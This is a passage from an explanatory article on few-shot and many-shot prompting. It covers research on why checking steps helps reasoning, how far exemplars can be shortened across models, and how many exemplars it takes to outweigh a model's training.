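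Wang and Reid then examined what the extra text contained in pairs where only one solution was right. Checking distinguished the successful longer solutions from the unsuccessful ones, but restating and elaborating didn't. For the chair problem, a restatement would be "so the shop now has 38 chairs in total", and a check would be "38 − 20 + 12 = 30, which is what it started with". This part is a correlation, since the models chose when to check.

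In a second experiment, the researchers intervened by rewriting solutions in short and long versions with the same facts and operations, hiding the numbers, and having a model finish from there. The longer versions usually helped by 1 to 4 points, though the benefit depended on who had written the text. Meaningless filler of the same length provided none of this benefit.

Wang and Reid use "content" differently from Li and colleagues, so their subtitle's "content, not length" doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' "structure, not content". Li and colleagues use the word for the digits, the answers and words like "wait", and treat checking an earlier step as structure, whereas Wang and Reid treat checking as content. Both results suggest that what each step contributes to the solution matters, and that neither length nor typical vocabulary can replace it. Neither experiment varied exemplars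 in a prompt, so the results describe what good reasoning contains, not how to get it from a model.

### What still has to come from the prompt

Training can't supply information that a model has never seen, such as a particular shop's conventions. The shop might count boxes as stock when it orders them, not when they arrive, and want every answer written as "Stock: 38 (30 − 12 + 20)". An instruction could state both conventions, but one worked example shows the exact layout, and a second with an undelivered order shows how the counting rule works.

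When Alfageeh and colleagues cut down exemplars for writing logical formulas, the amount they had to keep depended heavily on the model. Mistral Small, with 24 billion weights, needed 62% of the characters when it always picked the most probable token. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, needed 13%, or about 29 tokens. Larger models generally needed less, but Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights needed considerably less than Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

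The shortened prompts often worked for other models too. In 22 of 30 combinations, a second model produced usable output, and these outputs matched the expected formulas 78% of the time on average. Llama 3.3's very short prompt did much worse, at about 49%. A prompt that contains almost nothing works only if the model has already learned what the prompt leaves out, and models differ in what they have learned. A company that may later switch models therefore has a reason not to shorten exemplars too far.

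Exemplars can also change how long an ordinary model reasons. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with long exemplars written by reasoning models. The prompted models imitated the reflection and backtracking in these exemplars, and were more accurate than with short handwritten ones in 45 of 48 comparisons. For the instruction-trained Llama model, accuracy on a task of joining the last letters of words rose from 41.7% to as much as 88.3%. On GSM8K, however, the longest exemplars lowered its accuracy from 77.0% to 62.0%.

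These comparisons have no zero-shot baseline, which matters because the long exemplars may only have undone part of the harm from the short ones. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 59.0% with the short exemplars and at most 63.8% with long ones, while Li and colleagues measured 84.8% for the same model without exemplars. The two teams used different prompts and grading, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

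Many-shot prompting, which fills the context with dozens or hundreds of exemplars, gives the prompt more weight against training. Suppose that training favours the usual way of doing a task at odds of $K$ to 1, and that each exemplar is $r$ times as probable if the task follows the shop's own rule. In the simple Bayesian account, the shop's rule becomes the more probable one when

$$r^n > K \quad\Rightarrow\quad n > \frac{\ln K}{\ln r}$$

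With $r = 1.5$, it takes 14 exemplars to overcome odds of 199 to 1, and 35 to overcome odds of a million to 1. If the evidence grows only with the square root of the number of exemplars, as in the earlier illustration of Bigelow and colleagues' discount, the numbers rise to 171 and 1,161. Exemplars can therefore still overcome stronger training, but the number needed can exceed what most people would write by hand.

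Yang, Yang and colleagues' tests with faulty exemplars are consistent with this. A few exemplars with false working did little harm, but 40 halved accuracy, both on GSM8K and on questions about dates. The model that learned to reverse "yes" and "no" had only 8 billion weights, although earlier work had suggested that only much larger models could do this. The influence of many exemplars would help a shop whose rule really is unusual, but anyone who uses many has to check them more carefully than someone who uses four.
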